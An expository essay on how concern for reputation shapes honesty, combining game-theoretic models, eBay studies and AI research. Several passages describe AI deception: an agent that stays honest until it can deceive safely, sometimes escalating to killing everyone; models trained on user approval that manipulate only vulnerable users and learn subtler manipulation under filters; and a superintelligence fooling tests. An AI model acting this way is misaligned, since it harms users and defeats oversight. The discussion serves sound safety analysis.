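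A stranger objection is that the system might try to freeze trust at a high level. It could behave well until nearly everyone trusted it, then kill everyone at once so that nobody could change their mind. The proponents reply that the goal they propose is the sum of trust over time, and dead people don't add to it. This answers the simplest version of the objection, but whether it answers others depends on how trust is measured. Suppose six people in ten trust the system. Killing the four doubters would raise the share of people who trust it from 60 to 100 per cent, but it wouldn't raise the number who do. Adding more people would raise that number.

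The critic also worried that a system still learning might settle on freezing trust even if that was not the best plan, just as some game-playing programs learn to pause a game they are about to lose. The proponents agreed that this was possible.

They were less sure why a system that had been honest for a long time would switch to deceit. Critics thought it would switch once it could get away with deceit, and a simple model supports this view.

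### When deceit earns more trust than honesty

Suppose an honest agent receives trust h in every round, on a scale from 0 to 1. A deceitful agent receives a larger amount, d, until someone exposes it, which happens with probability p in each round. After that it receives nothing. With discount factor δ, honesty is worth h/(1 − δ) in total. A lie survives into the next round with probability 1 − p, so deceit is worth d/(1 − δ(1 − p)). Deceit is worth more if

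p < (1 − δ)(d/h − 1)/δ.

With h = 0.6, d = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, the threshold is about 2.6 per cent. An agent therefore does better by lying if its lies take more than 38 rounds, on average, to be detected. The table shows how the threshold changes with patience when h and d stay the same.

| Discount factor | Deceit wins if the chance of exposure is below | Average life of a lie at that chance |
|---|---|---|
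| 0.5 | 50% | 2 rounds |
| 0.8 | 12.5% | 8 rounds |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 18 rounds |
| 0.95 | 2.6% | 38 rounds |
| 0.99 | 0.5% | 198 rounds |

An impatient agent lies even when exposure is likely, because it gets the extra trust now and loses trust later. This supports the proponents' view that long-term trust favours honesty. But if the agent is never caught (p = 0), deceiving gains it more trust (d) than honesty would (h), so it does better by deceiving at every discount factor.

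Honesty becomes more attractive when people reward it more. If h rises to 0.8, the threshold at δ = 0.95 falls from 2.6 to 0.7 per cent. Loyal supporters make honesty less attractive. If an exposed liar still receives 0.3 a round instead of nothing, the threshold doubles to 5.3 per cent. If he receives 0.6, he has no reason to be honest.

The model also shows why an agent might switch to deception late. Suppose the agent gets better at concealment, so that the chance of exposure starts at 10 per cent a round and halves every ten rounds. It drops below 2.6 per cent after about 20 rounds. An agent that foresees this improvement will stay honest for a few rounds longer, because exposure now would take away its chance to lie more safely later. A long honest record is therefore weak evidence about an agent that is still getting better at deceiving people.

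### Training language models on users' approval

Developers of language models have already met a mild version of this problem. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, within days of releasing it, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It thought this and other changes had weakened the reward that had kept flattery in check. Since OpenAI made several changes at once, the incident doesn't show how much the ratings contributed.

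In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams, Micah Carroll and colleagues isolated the effect of approval by training language models to win good ratings from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive the users, and some encouraged harmful habits that the user was already drawn to.

Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with everyone else. Such a model lies mainly to people who won't notice, so it is unlikely to be exposed, and anyone who tests it as an ordinary user will probably see nothing wrong. The users in these experiments were language models, so the results show what training on approval can produce but not how often real users would be deceived.

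### Working for show

Concern for reputation can distort conduct even when nobody lies. In Bengt Holmström's *Managerial Incentive Problems* (1999), which develops a model he first presented in 1982, nobody, including the manager, knows how able the manager is. His output each year is the sum of his ability, his effort and luck. Employers see only the output and pay him what they expect him to produce. He works hard so that they will think him able and pay him more later.

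He doesn't fool them, because they expect the effort and allow for it. But he can't stop either, since they would take the lower output as a sign of lower ability.

Suppose his career lasts ten years, he doesn't discount the future, and luck varies as much from year to year as ability does from one manager to another. One extra unit of output in the first year raises employers' estimate of his ability by 1/2 in the second year, 1/3 in the third, and so on down to 1/10 in the tenth. His pay rises by the same amounts, 1.93 in total, although the extra output was worth only 1, so he works too hard. By the third year an extra unit brings him 1.10, close to what it is worth, but in the ninth it brings only 0.10 and in the tenth nothing.

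If he also valued his employers' good opinion for its own sake, he would work harder in every year. That would be an improvement near the end of his career but would worsen the excess at the beginning.

### Advice that sounds biased

An adviser may stop telling the truth because she wants to seem honest. In *Political Correctness*, Morris (2001) gives the example of a social scientist who has good reasons to think that affirmative action is a poor way to fight racism. If she says so, the policymaker may suspect her of being racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend the policy, even though she and the policymaker want the same thing.

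His model also fits a financial adviser. Suppose a share is equally likely to do well or badly, and an honest adviser's information is right 80 per cent of the time. Dishonest advisers always say "buy", perhaps because they want to get rid of their own shares. The client starts out 90 per cent sure that his adviser is honest. If honest advisers report what they know, an adviser who says "don't buy" proves that she is honest. If she says "buy", the client's confidence that she is honest falls to 64 per cent if the share does badly, and to 88 per cent even if it does well and her advice was right.

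An adviser doesn't need a trust term in her utility function to care whether her client trusts her. When he is 90 per cent sure of her, her recommendation to buy a share raises his estimate of the chance that it will do well from 50 to 75 per cent. If he were only half sure of her, his estimate would rise to only 60 per cent. If she wants him to make good decisions later, she may therefore keep a good tip to herself today.

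Morris shows that if later decisions matter enough to the honest adviser, the client learns nothing from either kind of adviser. Honest advisers say "don't buy" more often to distinguish themselves, which makes "buy" look more suspicious, so dishonest advisers gain less from saying it. In the end, the advice doesn't help the client tell the two kinds apart.

Reputation still makes dishonest advisers give less biased advice and helps clients identify them. Morris finds that either benefit can outweigh the loss of sincere advice, depending on the circumstances.

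In his two-period model, an honest adviser can tell the truth in the second period, when she no longer needs a reputation. But an adviser with a large enough trust term would still want her client to think well of her after her last piece of advice, and might withhold an honest "buy" even then.

### The honest mechanic who loses his customers

*Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) describes a case in which concern for reputation destroys all the gains from dealing with an expert. A mechanic sees one customer after another, each of whom comes at most once. Each car is equally likely to need a new engine or a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. With illustrative numbers, the right repair is worth 1 to both the customer and the mechanic, the wrong one is worth −2 to both, and a customer who stays away gets 0. An ordinary mechanic wants to do the right repair every time, but one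 mechanic in a hundred always replaces the engine. Customers can see which repairs the mechanic did for earlier customers, but not whether the cars needed them.

An honest mechanic replaces half of the engines he sees and a bad one replaces all of them, so each replacement doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. After seven replacements in a row, the chance that he is bad is 56 per cent, and a customer would still hire him if she thought an ordinary mechanic would treat her honestly. After an eighth, the chance rises to 72 per cent, and she would not hire him even if she thought that.

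Now suppose the mechanic has replaced seven engines, all of which needed replacing, and the eighth car needs a new engine too. If he replaces it, he gets 1 now and no more customers. If he does a tune-up instead, he loses 2 but proves that he isn't a bad mechanic. With δ = 0.9, honest work for all later customers is worth 9 to him, so he does the tune-up, even though it is the wrong repair.

The eighth customer can predict that an ordinary mechanic will give her a tune-up and a bad one will replace her engine, whatever her car needs. Either way she loses 0.5 on average, so she stays away. Seven engine replacements are therefore enough to put an ordinary mechanic out of business, which gives him the same reason to do an unnecessary tune-up on the seventh car. The same logic applies to each earlier customer, back to the first, who also stays away even though 99 mechanics in 100 would prefer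 to be honest.

Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, find that this can happen whenever customers may stay away, nobody learns anything about the expert while they stay away, and every act that would attract them might look like a bad expert's work. They suggest that doctors and stockbrokers can face the same problem. The problem disappears if the chance that an expert is committed to honesty is high enough.

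Giving customers shorter memories doesn't solve the problem. In *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, a later analysis of the mechanic's game, customers who see a long stretch of recent history still stay away, partly because earlier customers stayed away. If customers see only a short stretch, the mechanic can be honest without suffering for it, but they learn too little to affect their choices. No length in between avoids both problems.

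Garages do have customers, so the complete collapse is best read as an extreme case. Ely and Välimäki show that the loss can be avoided when all parties have long-run interests, as a regular customer does. A milder effect seems more likely in practice. For instance, a doctor might refuse strong painkillers to a patient who needs them because she doesn't want a reputation for prescribing them too freely.

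### What sellers do with their ratings

Online markets give some idea of how much a good reputation is worth. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, had an established dealer sell matched lots of vintage postcards, some under his usual name and some under new names. Buyers were willing to pay more when he used his usual name, by 8.1 per cent of the selling price.

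That is a modest penalty for starting again. Suppose a seller takes $100 for an item that would cost him $60 to supply, never sends it, and opens a new account. He saves $60 but then earns about $8 less on each sale, so cheating is profitable unless he would make at least eight sales before the new account's reputation caught up. The estimate comes from one dealer selling one kind of goods, and buyers might worry more about fraud with expensive items.

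In a second experiment, Resnick and colleagues compared fairly new accounts with and without bad ratings. They were surprised to find that one or two bad ratings did not change what buyers would pay. A seller with a new account therefore has little reputation to protect.

Established sellers seem to have more to lose. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortacsu (2010) tracked eBay sellers and found that a seller's sales typically went from growing 5 per cent a week to shrinking 8 per cent after the first bad rating. Later bad ratings came 25 per cent faster and did much less damage. Sellers may take less care once they have lost a perfect record, but the same pattern would appear if their service was getting worse anyway.

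Sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and just before leaving they received more bad ratings than their lifetime average. Some may have been exploiting a reputation they no longer needed, like the opportunists in the ten-round trust game. Others may have been failing, with late deliveries and unhappy customers, and then given up. We can't tell these explanations apart from the ratings alone.

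Sellers can also get good ratings without selling anything. An earlier version of the study, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004), describes how they could "buy" a reputation by collecting good feedback as buyers. Someone who pays promptly for a hundred cheap items may get a hundred good ratings, none of which shows how he treats customers. In the model, better sellers gain more from doing this, so a bought reputation may still be some evidence of quality. Sellers who leave with bad records may come back under a new name. Other sellers bribe customers to delete bad reviews, or threaten to sue them.

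### Comparing remedies

The most direct remedy is to reward verified conduct instead of the trust it produces. For example, a developer can reward a language model for correct answers to math problems, whether or not users like the answers. This removes the incentive to flatter, but only for conduct that someone can check.

Checking results is not always enough. In Morris's model, the client always finds out how the share did, but the adviser still loses trust by saying "buy", even when she is right. A large enough bonus for accurate advice would make her honest, because the client keeps asking for her advice whatever he thinks of her. The same bonus would not make the mechanic honest, because it would make future customers more valuable to him, and he does unnecessary tune-ups to keep them. He needs customers to know that the engines he replaced were worn out. Ely and colleagues find that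 information about how well earlier repairs worked doesn't solve the problem unless it is perfectly accurate.

Better detection works well against plain lies. With h = 0.6, d = 0.9 and δ = 0.95, an agent with a 1 per cent chance of exposure each round expects 15.1 from deceit and 12 from honesty. Raising the chance to 3 per cent makes honesty the better choice. But an agent that is still learning may adapt to the detector. Williams and colleagues used other language models to filter out manipulative answers during training. Manipulation fell in some settings, but in others the models learned subtler forms of it.

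Delaying the reward allows more time for lies to be exposed. Suppose the agent receives the reward for each round of trust k rounds later, and only if nobody has exposed its deception by then. With a 1 per cent chance of exposure in each round, a delay of 24 rounds is enough to make honesty the better choice. If the chance is only 0.1 per cent, the delay has to be 387 rounds.

A long delay also makes the reward a weaker reason to resist other temptations. At δ = 0.95, a reward that arrives 24 rounds late is worth only 29 per cent as much now, so it must be more than three times as large as an immediate reward to outweigh the same immediate gain from betrayal.

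## Whether an agent gains by having a preference for trustworthiness

A second player with a conduct reward is honest, so he gets 3 from each first player who trusts him instead of the 5 he could have taken. But more people may trust him because he has the reward, and each time they do, he is 2 better off than if they had not.

### Frank's question

Frank (1987), in *If Homo Economicus Could Choose His Own Utility Function*, argues that a self-interested person would often want a conscience, because some profitable dealings are open only to people who can bind themselves to do something they will later prefer not to do.

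Suppose a pill would give the second player a permanent conduct reward of 2.5, and he can take it before a single trust game. If the first player sees him take it, she knows that he will honour her trust, so he gets 3 instead of 1. He should therefore take it even if he currently cares only about money. If he takes it in secret, it wins him no trust, and he gives up 2 whenever somebody trusts him anyway. He would do best with a sugar pill that she believes is real, because he could then betray her trust and get 5.

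An agent gains from a conscience only if other people can see it and can't easily mistake an imitation for it. Frank's example is the blush, which is harder to control than a verbal assurance. Blushing during a lie is embarrassing, but someone known to blush when he lies can reassure people by not blushing. People learn nothing from the calm face of someone who never blushes.

According to a review in The New York Review of Books, Frank argues more broadly that people who act on feelings such as guilt and sympathy do better than selfish calculators. The reviewer's example is a shopper who refuses cheap fruit from apartheid South Africa even after hearing an apparently convincing argument that a boycott won't help. In the trust game, there is always a convincing argument for taking the 5, so a second player with this stubbornness is a good partner.

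### How reliable the signal has to be

Suppose the first player asks each second player whether he will honour her trust, and watches his face. Trustworthy players pass this check with probability a and opportunists pass with probability f. She trusts whoever passes and refuses everyone else. A trustworthy player gets 3 if he passes and 1 if he fails, an average of 1 + 2a. An opportunist gets 5 or 1, an average of 1 + 4f. Trustworthiness therefore pays only if

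a > 2f.

An opportunist can afford to fail more often because passing gains him 4, compared with 2 for a trustworthy player.

| Trustworthy players who pass | Opportunists who pass | Trustworthy players earn | Opportunists earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 90% | 40% | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 60% | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| 60% | 40% | 2.2 | 2.6 |

The check in the last row is better than chance, but opportunists still earn more. For honest players to earn more, a check that is equally accurate for both kinds of player has to be right more than two thirds of the time. People in Frank, Gilovich and Regan's experiment predicted better than chance, but that is not enough to show that honest players would earn more at these stakes.

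Imitation may also take effort. In the third row, opportunists earn 0.6 more than trustworthy players, so they would earn less if imitation reduced their payoff by more than 0.6. *Coevolution of deception and preferences* (2019) shows more generally that, under mild assumptions, an efficient outcome is stable if and only if the gain from deviating is smaller than the effective cost of deception.

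All this assumes that the first player follows the result of her check, which isn't always sensible. With the check in the second row, if fewer than 18 per cent of second players are trustworthy, even one who passes has less than a one-in-three chance of being trustworthy, so the first player should refuse everybody. If more than 75 per cent are trustworthy, one who fails is quite likely to be a trustworthy person who blushes easily. The first player should then trust everybody, so opportunists get 5 every time.

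### Which preferences spread

People don't choose their consciences, so economists have asked which preferences would become common if people with higher payoffs had more children or more imitators. Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari pioneered this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992, and Güth and Kliemt (1994), in *Competition or Co-operation*, applied it to trust. People choose whatever best satisfies their own preferences, including any satisfaction λ they get from having been honest. But the number of people with each preference grows or shrinks according to material payoffs, which exclude λ.

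Güth and Kliemt (2004), in *The Evolution of Trust(worthiness) in the Net*, compare this with competition between firms. The engineers who run a company may care about quality and hardly think about profit, but the company survives only if quality is profitable.

With the check in the second row of the table, trustworthy players earn more than opportunists when they make up between 18 and 75 per cent of the population. Their share grows to about 75 per cent and stops there, because above that level people trust everyone. If it starts below 18 per cent, nobody trusts on purpose. Opportunists then earn more only when a first player trusts someone by mistake, but this is enough to make trustworthiness slowly die out. Güth and Kliemt also find, more generally, that when checks are costly or unreliable, trustworthiness can survive alongside some cheating if enough people are trustworthy to begin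 with.

It is much less certain whether real populations contain a stable minority of cheats for this reason. Carmichael (1995), in *Cheaters never prosper, sometimes*, notes that in Frank's 1988 model, a small increase in the number of cheats soon reverses itself. But many other attractive evolutionary models have no small, stable share of cheats. Carmichael was commenting on the idea that sociopathy evolved, which he thought nobody could establish without better evidence about early human societies.

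Checking can also become less common. Güth and colleagues model how people's ability to check evolves alongside their trustworthiness. If a perfectly accurate check reduces the first player's payoff by 0.2, she gains by checking only when between 10 and 80 per cent of second players are trustworthy. Below that range she does better by refusing everyone, and above it by trusting everyone. Once first players who don't check are willing to trust, second players earn more from honesty than from betrayal only if more than half of first players check.

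These two conditions can make the population cycle. When nearly everyone is honest, people who buy information to check others earn less than those who don't, so checking becomes rare. Opportunists then multiply until checking is worthwhile again, and then honesty recovers. In Güth and colleagues' model the cycle never settles down, although it did in earlier models where players chose whether to buy information.

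Güth and Kliemt saw signs of the first part of this cycle on eBay in 2004. Buyers seemed rather careless, which suggested they thought nearly all sellers were honest. Buyers who believed this had no reason to screen sellers, so Güth and Kliemt expected fraud to increase. They also saw an opportunity for any organisation that could track traders' conduct cheaply and reliably.

### When nobody can see preferences

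The visibility of preferences matters beyond questions of trust. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya (2007), in *Evolution of Preferences*, study randomly matched pairs who play a two-person game. If players can see each other's preferences, only an efficient outcome can be stable. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 3, 0, 5 and 1, that means mutual cooperation. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be a Nash equilibrium of the game in material payoffs, so both players defect in the prisoner's dilemma and the first player refuses in the trust game.

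Whether an agent gains from a preference for trustworthiness can depend on whether others can recognise it. Suppose everybody defects, and a few people appear who cooperate with anyone who shares their preferences and defect against everyone else. If they can recognise one another, they get 3 when they meet and 1 otherwise, while the others always get 1, so they spread. If preferences are invisible, a person who prefers to be trustworthy is treated like everyone else and earns less whenever he acts on that preference.

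A preference for trustworthiness that others can't observe might still benefit an agent if it changes how the agent behaves when deciding whether to trust others. Adriani and Sonderegger (2009), in *Trust, Introspection, and Market Participation*, assume that people judge others partly by looking at themselves. Trustworthy people then expect strangers to be more trustworthy and trade with them more. In some cases, they gain more from the extra trade than they lose by not cheating.

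In the running game this isn't quite enough. Suppose people take each role equally often, trustworthy people trust everyone, and opportunists trust no one. If 60 per cent of people are trustworthy, a trustworthy person averages 1.8 as first player, 0.8 more than an opportunist. As second player, he gives up 2 each time someone trusts him, or 1.2 on average, which is more than he gains as first player. If betrayal yielded 4 instead of 5, he would give up only 0.6 on average and come out ahead.

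### Meeting people like oneself

Dekel and colleagues also assume that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. But people often live near, work with and marry people who resemble them, so someone with an unusual preference may meet others who share it more often than they would by chance. In *Morality*, Alger and Weibull (2016) show that this favours a partly moral preference, even in a large population where nobody can see anyone else's preferences.

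They call an agent with this preference Homo moralis. In a two-person game, if it plays x and its partner plays y, its utility is

U = (1 − κ) × π(x, y) + κ × π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is the agent's actual material payoff, and π(x, x) is what it would get if its partner acted the same way. The weight κ, between 0 and 1, is the agent's degree of morality. An agent with κ = 0 is purely self-interested, while one with κ = 1 follows a version of Immanuel Kant's rule to act only in ways you could want everyone to act.

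The degree of morality (κ) that evolution favours equals the chance that a rare type's partner is of the same type. Alger and Weibull prove that a population with this κ can resist any preference that leads to different behaviour, and that any such preference is unstable. Self-interest is unstable because a few slightly generous newcomers receive some of the benefits of each other's generosity, while the self-interested majority hardly ever meets them and so gains little from it.

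Suppose a coin toss decides who is the first player in the running game, and each agent plans what it would do in either role. Planning to betray gains an agent 2 when it is the second player and the first player trusts it. But if its partner had the same plan, the agent would lose 3 when it was the first player. It gives this imagined loss a weight of κ, so it plans to honour trust if 3κ ≥ 2, or κ ≥ 2/3.

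The threshold for trusting is much lower. An agent that expects betrayal loses 1 by trusting. But if its partner trusted it too, it could betray that partner and get 5 instead of 1. It weights this gain of 4 by κ, so it trusts if 4κ > 1. At κ = 0.5, two agents with this preference will trust each other and then betray each other. Each averages 2.5 over the two roles, which is better than the 1 that self-interested agents get but worse than the 3 they could get by being honest. Alger and Weibull find something similar in the game with an investor and a trustee. At intermediate degrees of morality, investors send money even though trustees return less than investors sent.

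Matching like with like thus produces trust more easily than trustworthiness, at least at these stakes. Alger and Weibull note that earlier work on siblings led to behaviour corresponding to κ = 0.5. Even that value would not make the second player honest.

People can also influence whom they meet. *Preference Evolution under Partner Choice* (2023) argues that the indirect evolutionary approach is incomplete unless it includes how preferences affect matching. Choosing partners could help honest people find one another, but they would have to be able to recognise honesty in others, so the problem of visibility remains.

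### Wanting to deserve trust

In *Deserving Trust, II*, Andrew Critch describes a preference of his own that doesn't depend on anyone seeing what he does. Critch's father kept every promise he made to him, and at about 13 Critch decided to do the same. For some years afterwards, he tried to explain everything he wanted in terms of his own experiences, and treated getting on with other people as a means to better experiences.

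He gave up this theory after he fell in love. He had built a little stack of rocks for the woman while walking alone on a beach, and found that he wanted it to stay standing even though he never expected her to see it. He concluded that he wanted to deserve her trust by doing what she would want, whether or not she ever knew.

Critch compares this with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor offers you two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if she predicted you would take only that box, and nothing if she predicted you would take both. She has already made her prediction, so you get $1,000 more by taking both, whatever she predicted. But if she predicts well, people who take only the second box usually find the million in it.

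In the trust game, the first player is in the predictor's position. Once she has trusted the second player, he always gets 2 more by betraying her, but she trusts him only if she expects him not to. Critch argues that your character affects how people who know you well treat you before you have done anything, because they can imagine how you would behave before deciding whether to rely on you. When someone has trusted Critch and can no longer watch or punish him, he asks himself whether they would have trusted him if they had imagined what he is about to do.

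He gains from being honest only if other people can read him well enough. Let a be the chance that the first player expects honesty if he will be honest, and f the chance that she expects it if he won't be. His average payoffs are again 1 + 2a if he is honest and 1 + 4f if he isn't, so if she is equally good at predicting both, she must be right more than two thirds of the time for him to gain. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor who is right 50.1 per cent of the time is good enough, because $1,000 is so small compared with $1 million. Critch describes the influence of our character on other people's expectations as weak and noisy but not zero. An influence that weak isn't enough for the trust game, though it might be for Newcomb's problem.

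The argument gives a self-interested player a reason to become honest before he meets the first player. But once she has trusted him, he can accept every step of the argument and still get 2 more by betraying her. Philosophers disagree about Newcomb's problem for much the same reason. A conscience avoids this difficulty by changing what the player wants. Critch says that he himself wants to deserve trust in any case.

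### When nobody is looking

Suppose an electrician remembers, after the plaster has dried, that he left a bad joint inside the wall. The owner is delighted with his work and will probably never find out. If he values her trust, he has a reason to say nothing, because telling her might reduce it, but if he wants to deserve her trust, he has to tell her and open up the wall.

Likewise, in a trust game where betrayal stays secret, a second player who wants only the first player's good opinion takes the 5, while one with a large enough conduct reward does not.

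Many people seem to care about looking honest even when they aren't. In the experiment reported in *Honest Lies*, participants predicted die rolls, then reported the results themselves and earned more if their predictions were accurate. Anyone who planned to lie about the rolls could have earned more by choosing predictions to suit the lie. Participants did lie about the rolls, but they made surprisingly little use of this opportunity, and 95 per cent gave up some money to appear honest.

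Wanting to be trusted can also earn an agent more than wanting to deserve trust. Suppose first players trust anyone with a clean public record, and one deal in ten is secret. Someone who wants only to be trusted is honest in public and cheats in secret, so he averages 3.2 per deal, while someone who wants to deserve trust gets 3. If first players could see the cheater's motive, they would refuse to make secret deals with him and his average would fall to 2.8. Wanting to deserve trust therefore earns more only if first players can see motives as well as past conduct.

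### Whether artificial agents would have a sense of honour

In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that human honour is a product of evolution that an AI need not share. People benefit from a reputation for keeping promises, but the benefits come much later. A general dislike of lying and cheating was easier to evolve than a tendency to keep one's word only when one's reputation is at stake. This would explain why people keep some promises that no longer benefit them, and occasionally even choose death over dishonour.

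Developers train an AI by a different process, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that it would produce the same shortcut. They add that honour isn't reliable even among humans. Not every culture expects people to keep deals with strangers, and European colonists broke treaties with Native American tribes who could no longer resist them. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, would be in the colonists' position because nobody could punish it for breaking a promise, so it would have no practical reason to keep one.

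They accept that deals can work when people can tell who will keep them. In their example, a used car on sale for $8,000 is worth $10,000 if it runs and nothing if it doesn't. A buyer who can't tell should pay only if she is at least 80 per cent sure it runs. A clever salesman might be honest with mechanics and sell broken cars to everyone else.

Yudkowsky and Soares also describe FairBot, a program that researchers at their institute designed to play a single prisoner's dilemma against programs whose code it can read. FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate. Two FairBots cooperate even if their code differs. Their cooperation fits Dekel and colleagues' result that visible preferences lead to efficient outcomes, but it depends entirely on what each program can prove about the other, not on a sense of honour.

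The salesman is a problem for Critch because his principle protects gullible people, but his argument from prediction covers only people who can judge the second player's character. If the first player trusts everyone who smiles at her, then a and f are both 1, and the second player's character has no influence on her decision. The comparison with Newcomb's problem then gives the second player no reason to honour her trust. Under Critch's test, he should still honour it, because she wouldn't have trusted him if she had imagined the betrayal.

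The results on visibility weaken the claim that honour is merely an accident of human history. Neither the condition a > 2f nor Dekel and colleagues' theorem depends on human genes or tribal life, so any agents whose partners can read them well enough may gain by being trustworthy. But Yudkowsky and Soares think people can't read a superintelligence well and that it could fool any test people gave it. If its preferences are effectively hidden, a preference for honesty brings it no extra trust, so the same results support their pessimism.

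The evolutionary models also leave out the fact that AI developers can reward honest conduct directly, even when honesty has no other advantage for the AI. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that weaker systems trained to talk like honourable people may keep their deals, but they expect this to break down as a system becomes far more intelligent. Their prediction is about how training shapes an AI's preferences, so models of which preferences earn the highest payoffs can't settle it.

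If they are right that preferences may change, reading an AI's current preferences accurately isn't enough. They compare a young AI's promise to one made by a four-year-old, which few adults would feel obliged to keep. Suppose the first player in the trust game can see that the second is completely honest today, but his preferences may change before he acts, and if they do, he will betray her. At the usual payoffs, she should trust him as long as the chance of such a change is below two thirds. If she would lose 100 instead of 1 when betrayed, the chance has to be below 2 per cent.

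## Reputation rewards in reinforcement-learning agents

A reinforcement-learning agent is a program that tries out actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the discounted sum of its rewards. The reward serves as a utility function, so a programmer can add a trust term to it. Researchers call such an addition to the game's payoff an intrinsic reward. The agent learns only from its own experience, so it may never find a better plan that a player in a game-theoretic model could work out from its utilities. An intrinsic reward can therefore help even where a good reputation already increases the agent's payoff, by making that benefit easier to discover.

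### Why the value of a reputation is hard to learn

In the donation game with c = 1 and b = 3, an agent that helps immediately loses 1. It gains something back only after an observer approves of it and a later partner responds to its good reputation. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) calls the difficulty of tracing rewards back through other agents' judgements the "influence attribution problem".

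Suppose a good reputation raises an agent's chance of receiving help next time from 30 to 70 per cent. Helping then increases its later reward by 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 on average, which is 0.2 more than the 1 it gives up by helping. But the agent receives either 0 or 3 each time, so an advantage of 0.2 is hard to detect. The agent would have to try helping and refusing nearly 400 times each for the advantage to be twice its standard error, even if it knew which later reward resulted from which action.

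Learning is harder still when the other agents are also learning. Early in training, agents act almost at random and mostly ignore reputations. If a good reputation raises the chance of being helped only from 45 to 55 per cent, an agent that helps gains 0.3 on average and loses 1, so it learns to refuse. Once the others have also learned to refuse, a good reputation no longer brings any help.

In *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Anastassacos, García and colleagues found that learning agents often failed to cooperate even with a good assessment rule. Ten agents met in random pairs and played a prisoner's dilemma in which cooperating cost 1 and gave the partner a benefit b. A central authority labelled them good or bad by stern judging, and the agents learned how to respond to the labels. With b = 5, they cooperated barely more than under a useless rule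 that labelled everyone bad. Models in which agents copy successful strategies had predicted about 70 per cent cooperation. Even with b = 10, the learning agents cooperated only about 40 per cent of the time.

Anastassacos and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, they replaced some learners with commitment types that always cooperated with good partners and defected against bad ones. When these made up 20 per cent of the population, the other agents reliably learned to do the same.

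The other remedy was an intrinsic reward based on the payoff an agent would get from playing against a copy of itself. This has the same form as the utility of Alger and Weibull's Homo moralis. With b = 5, an agent that cooperates with its copy gets 4, and one that defects gets 0. If this imagined payoff has weight κ and the real one has weight 1 − κ, cooperating with a partner who has the same label as the agent is better when 4κ > 1 − κ, or κ > 0.2. It is better even if reputation brings no later benefit. (The formula and the text of the study disagree about which payoff gets the weight of 0.6 used in its main results, but κ is above 0.2 on either reading.)

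This reward raised cooperation to at most about 75 per cent, because it didn't teach the agents what the labels meant. Some learned to cooperate with partners labelled good and others with partners labelled bad. Commitment types show the other agents by example which label to cooperate with. With the intrinsic reward in place, a 5 per cent share of commitment types was enough to bring cooperation to at least 90 per cent.

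The agents did much worse when they also had to learn how to label one another. Even when half the population were commitment types, the learners cooperated only 30 per cent of the time. Adding the intrinsic reward raised this to 80 per cent, and the agents usually settled on image scoring. Neither remedy rewarded an agent for having a good reputation.

### Rewarding contribution relative to the group

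In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021) at the AI company DeepMind gave agents a reward that they described as a motivation for reputation. They used a game called Clean Up, in which five players move around a 23-by-16 grid containing an orchard and a river. Players earn one point for each apple they collect. The river gradually fills with pollution, and the dirtier it is, the more slowly apples grow back. Cleaning it benefits everyone, but a player has to leave the orchard to do it. Players can also fine one another, but they lose some of their own points when they do.

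Each agent's total reward was

game payoff − α × (shortfall below the group's average contribution) − β × (excess above it).

An agent's contribution was a running total of its recent cleaning that faded by 3 per cent at every step. McKee and colleagues drew α between 2.4 and 3.0 for each agent and β between 0.16 and 0.20. With α = 2.7 and β = 0.18, an agent one unit below the average loses the value of nearly three apples at every step. An agent one unit above loses less than a fifth of an apple, a small penalty that represents a dislike of being exploited.

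McKee and colleagues compared play under two conditions. In the identifiable condition, agents received data on every group member's cleaning. In the anonymous condition, they received data only on cleaning within nine squares of them. The team trained 120 agents for each condition and recruited 120 people, who played under both. In the identifiable condition, people had avatars of different colours and saw a bar showing each player's contribution. In the anonymous condition, the other players looked alike, and people saw only their own bar.

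| Average per round of the game | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | People, identifiable | People, anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps the group spent cleaning | 422 | 299 | 396 | 337 |
| Points the group earned | 604 | 339 | 1,227 | 982 |
| Turn-taking score | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.58 |

The turn-taking score is 0 if one player makes every trip to the river and 1 if all five rotate. Groups that took turns more also earned more. The agents correctly predicted the direction of each change among people but exaggerated its size. Being identifiable increased cleaning by 41 per cent among agents and 18 per cent among people, and it raised the turn-taking score by 0.19 among agents and only 0.04 among people. (People played longer rounds with different growth rates, so their totals are not comparable with the agents'.)

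This motivation for reputation compares an agent's own cleaning with the cleaning it knows about. Despite its name, it doesn't measure anyone's trust in the agent or opinion of it. Two agents with the same record in the same group would get the same reward even if everyone trusted one and nobody trusted the other. Anonymity reduces the penalty by hiding other agents' work from the agent, not by hiding from them how little it cleans. An agent that stays in the orchard may not detect how much the others are cleaning, so its reward may not reflect that it has fallen behind.

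The reward is therefore closer to a dislike of inequality, and McKee and colleagues note that its form resembles earlier models of that motive. Like those models, it does not penalize agents when everyone in the group is equally idle. If nobody cleans, nobody is below average, and the first agent to start cleaning receives the small penalty for being above average.

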